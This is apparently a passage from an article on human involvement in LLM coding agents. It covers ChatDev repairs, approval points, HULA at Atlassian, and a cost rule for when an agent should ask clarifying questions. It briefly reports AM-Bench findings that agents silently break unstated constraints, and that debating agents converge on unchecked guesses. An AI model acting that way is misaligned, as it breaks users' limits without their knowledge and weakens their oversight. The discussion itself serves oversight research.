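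They then tried to repair ChatDev, first by rewriting the role prompts to clarify the hierarchy and keep each agent to its role, and then by changing the one-way sequence of phases to a cycle so that work could return to an earlier phase. They also tried prompt and structure changes on AG2, another multi-agent system. The repairs raised ChatDev's success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points, but better role prompts can't replace a check that the system doesn't perform, and Cemri et al. conclude that simple fixes are not enough for reliable results.

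Newer evidence also gives little reason to add roles by default. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved context often matched or beat groups at much lower cost. It also cites research showing that pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views in debates between agents.

The pair of agents in *Ask or Assume?* beat a single agent, but one of the two had a separate job and the pair could get new information from the user. Agents that only talk to each other can't get that information. If a programmer agent assumes that the monthly report uses UTC and a reviewer agent assumes New York time, ten more turns of discussion won't show which is right and may only lead them to agree on a guess.

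### Where a person can join the discussion

A person can approve the plan before any agent writes code. Misunderstandings are easier to fix at this point because the agents have nothing to undo. *iReDev* (2025), a system in which agents write software requirements, pauses for confirmation whenever it produces a major document. Clients check that the list of requirements matches what they want, and requirements engineers check the technical documents. The system saves their corrections for later agents to read.

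A person can also correct a single turn, for example when the reviewer agent tells the programmer agent to use the wrong time zone. This requires following the discussion live, which makes it the most demanding way to take part. Breaking a deadlock takes less attention, because the harness can alert a person when two agents repeat the same positions or reach their turn limit, and show the disagreement as one question. Without such a rule, the position of whichever agent spoke last may be adopted when the turn limit is reached.

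Reviewing the finished code is the most familiar option, since developers already review one another's pull requests. But by then the agents may have built a lot on a wrong assumption. *Loop Engineering* (2026) recommends focusing people's effort on a few decisions with serious consequences and keeping a machine-readable record of each approval.

Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, deployed a system with several of these entry points. HULA (Human-in-the-Loop LLM-based Agents) reads a Jira work item, writes a plan, writes the code and opens a pull request. Engineers can refine the plan and review the code along the way. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests, which shows that engineers found many of the results good enough to use. We can't calculate a success rate from this figure because it leaves out the work items that ended without a merge.

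According to *AppLooper* (2026), engineers in the deployment thought HULA could reduce the effort of planning and coding for some straightforward tasks, but they still had concerns about code quality. A follow-up by Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents*, evaluated the code with functional tests and a GPT-based measure of similarity. The merge count and the engineers' opinions don't measure how much the people contributed, which would require running HULA on the same work items without them.

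None of the studies described here compares the same discussion with and without a person. That comparison would need three versions of the system: one with no outside input, one in which a person replies at fixed points, and one in which a model with no extra information replies at the same points. The third version would show whether an extra turn helps by itself. Detecting a difference of 8 points would again take about 300 attempts per version. If each attempt needed ten minutes of a person's attention, the version with a person would take 50 hours, which helps explain why researchers usually simulate the user.

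### Are people worth the interruption?

The best argument for involving people is that they know what they want. A program that rewrites requests, or a group of agents that have all read the same vague request, can only guess. A person can also decide that the request was wrong, for example because customers now need a weekly report. Scale AI makes a similar point about product intent, business norms and "the one thing the PM never wrote down".

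The main argument against asking users clarifying questions is the time and attention it takes. A question that takes one minute to answer may hold up an agent for an hour if the user is in a meeting. Each interruption also takes the user away from other work, and if an agent asks nine questions per task, its users will soon answer without thinking.

Approval steps have a related weakness, which is that a logged approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked the plan. If an agent's plan is wrong in 20% of tasks, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong plans lets 4% of tasks go ahead with a wrong plan, while a hurried reviewer who catches 20% lets 16% go ahead. A team can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by occasionally submitting a plan with a known one.

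People's answers to clarifying questions also vary. One user might answer the time-zone question with "New York", another with "same as the invoices" and a third with "whatever we do now". These answers differ in content as well as wording, and the agent has to interpret each of them. Asking can therefore reduce the effect of a vague first message but add variation later in the run. Offering named options limits this added variation.

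On balance, there is good reason to involve people when they can supply information that nobody else has, but little reason to have them confirm what a test could check. A team is likely to get more from asking a person two well-chosen questions than from having someone approve every step.

### Choosing for one bug report

A question, a generated prompt and no intervention suit different problems:

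- Ask when the missing fact exists only in somebody's head and a wrong guess would cost more than the question.
- Change the prompt when the information already exists in writing but the agent repeatedly fails to use it, or when the same fact applies to many tasks. A generated prompt then has to pass the acceptance test described earlier.
- Otherwise, leave the request alone, let the agent search the repository, and have it state any assumption it makes.

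The first rule needs a rough estimate. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong after it has searched the repository, r the chance that the user's answer would correct it, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. Asking pays if:

p × r × L > c

Suppose a user writes, "The monthly report leaves out the last day of the month. Please fix it." The agent has found that the server uses UTC, that the company is in New York, and that the program stores a copy of every report it sends to customers. Asking the user a question would take 5 minutes of their time, including the interruption, and the answer would correct a wrong guess nine times out of ten. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

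| Open point | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected saving from asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which function compares the dates? | about 0% | 30 minutes | about 0 minutes | Search the code |
| Which time zone ends the month? | 30% | 60 minutes | 16 minutes | Ask |
| Should old reports change too? | 10% | 600 minutes | 54 minutes | Ask |
| What should the new test be called? | 5% | 5 minutes | 0.2 minutes | Assume |

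The agent would send one message: "Should the month end at midnight in New York or in UTC? And should I also correct the reports that customers already have, or only new ones?" Both questions are about what the user wants and take a few words to answer. The agent would probably guess right about the old reports, but the question is still worth asking because changing them could be hard to undo.

*AM-Bench* (2026) supports paying special attention to limits like this one. When a request left out or blurred the goal, agents' completion rate fell by 57 points, so the problem was easy to see. When it left out context, agents used about 67,000 more tokens without solving more tasks. When it left out a constraint, their completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the rate at which they obeyed the constraint fell by 73 points. An agent may break an unstated limit without giving any sign of it, so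 users should state such limits at the start, and agents should ask before any action that could break one.

After the user replies, the New York rule should go into the context file because it applies to every report, while the decision about old reports applies only to this task. If the agent has every fact it needs but still skips the tests after its edit, another question won't help, and the team should try a clearer instruction or have the harness run the tests.

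The estimates of p will be poor at first, but a team can improve them by having the agent write down its best guess before each question. If the user's answers about time zones match the guess 19 times out of 20, p is about 5% and the expected time saved falls to under 3 minutes. The agent should then stop asking about time zones and state its assumption instead.
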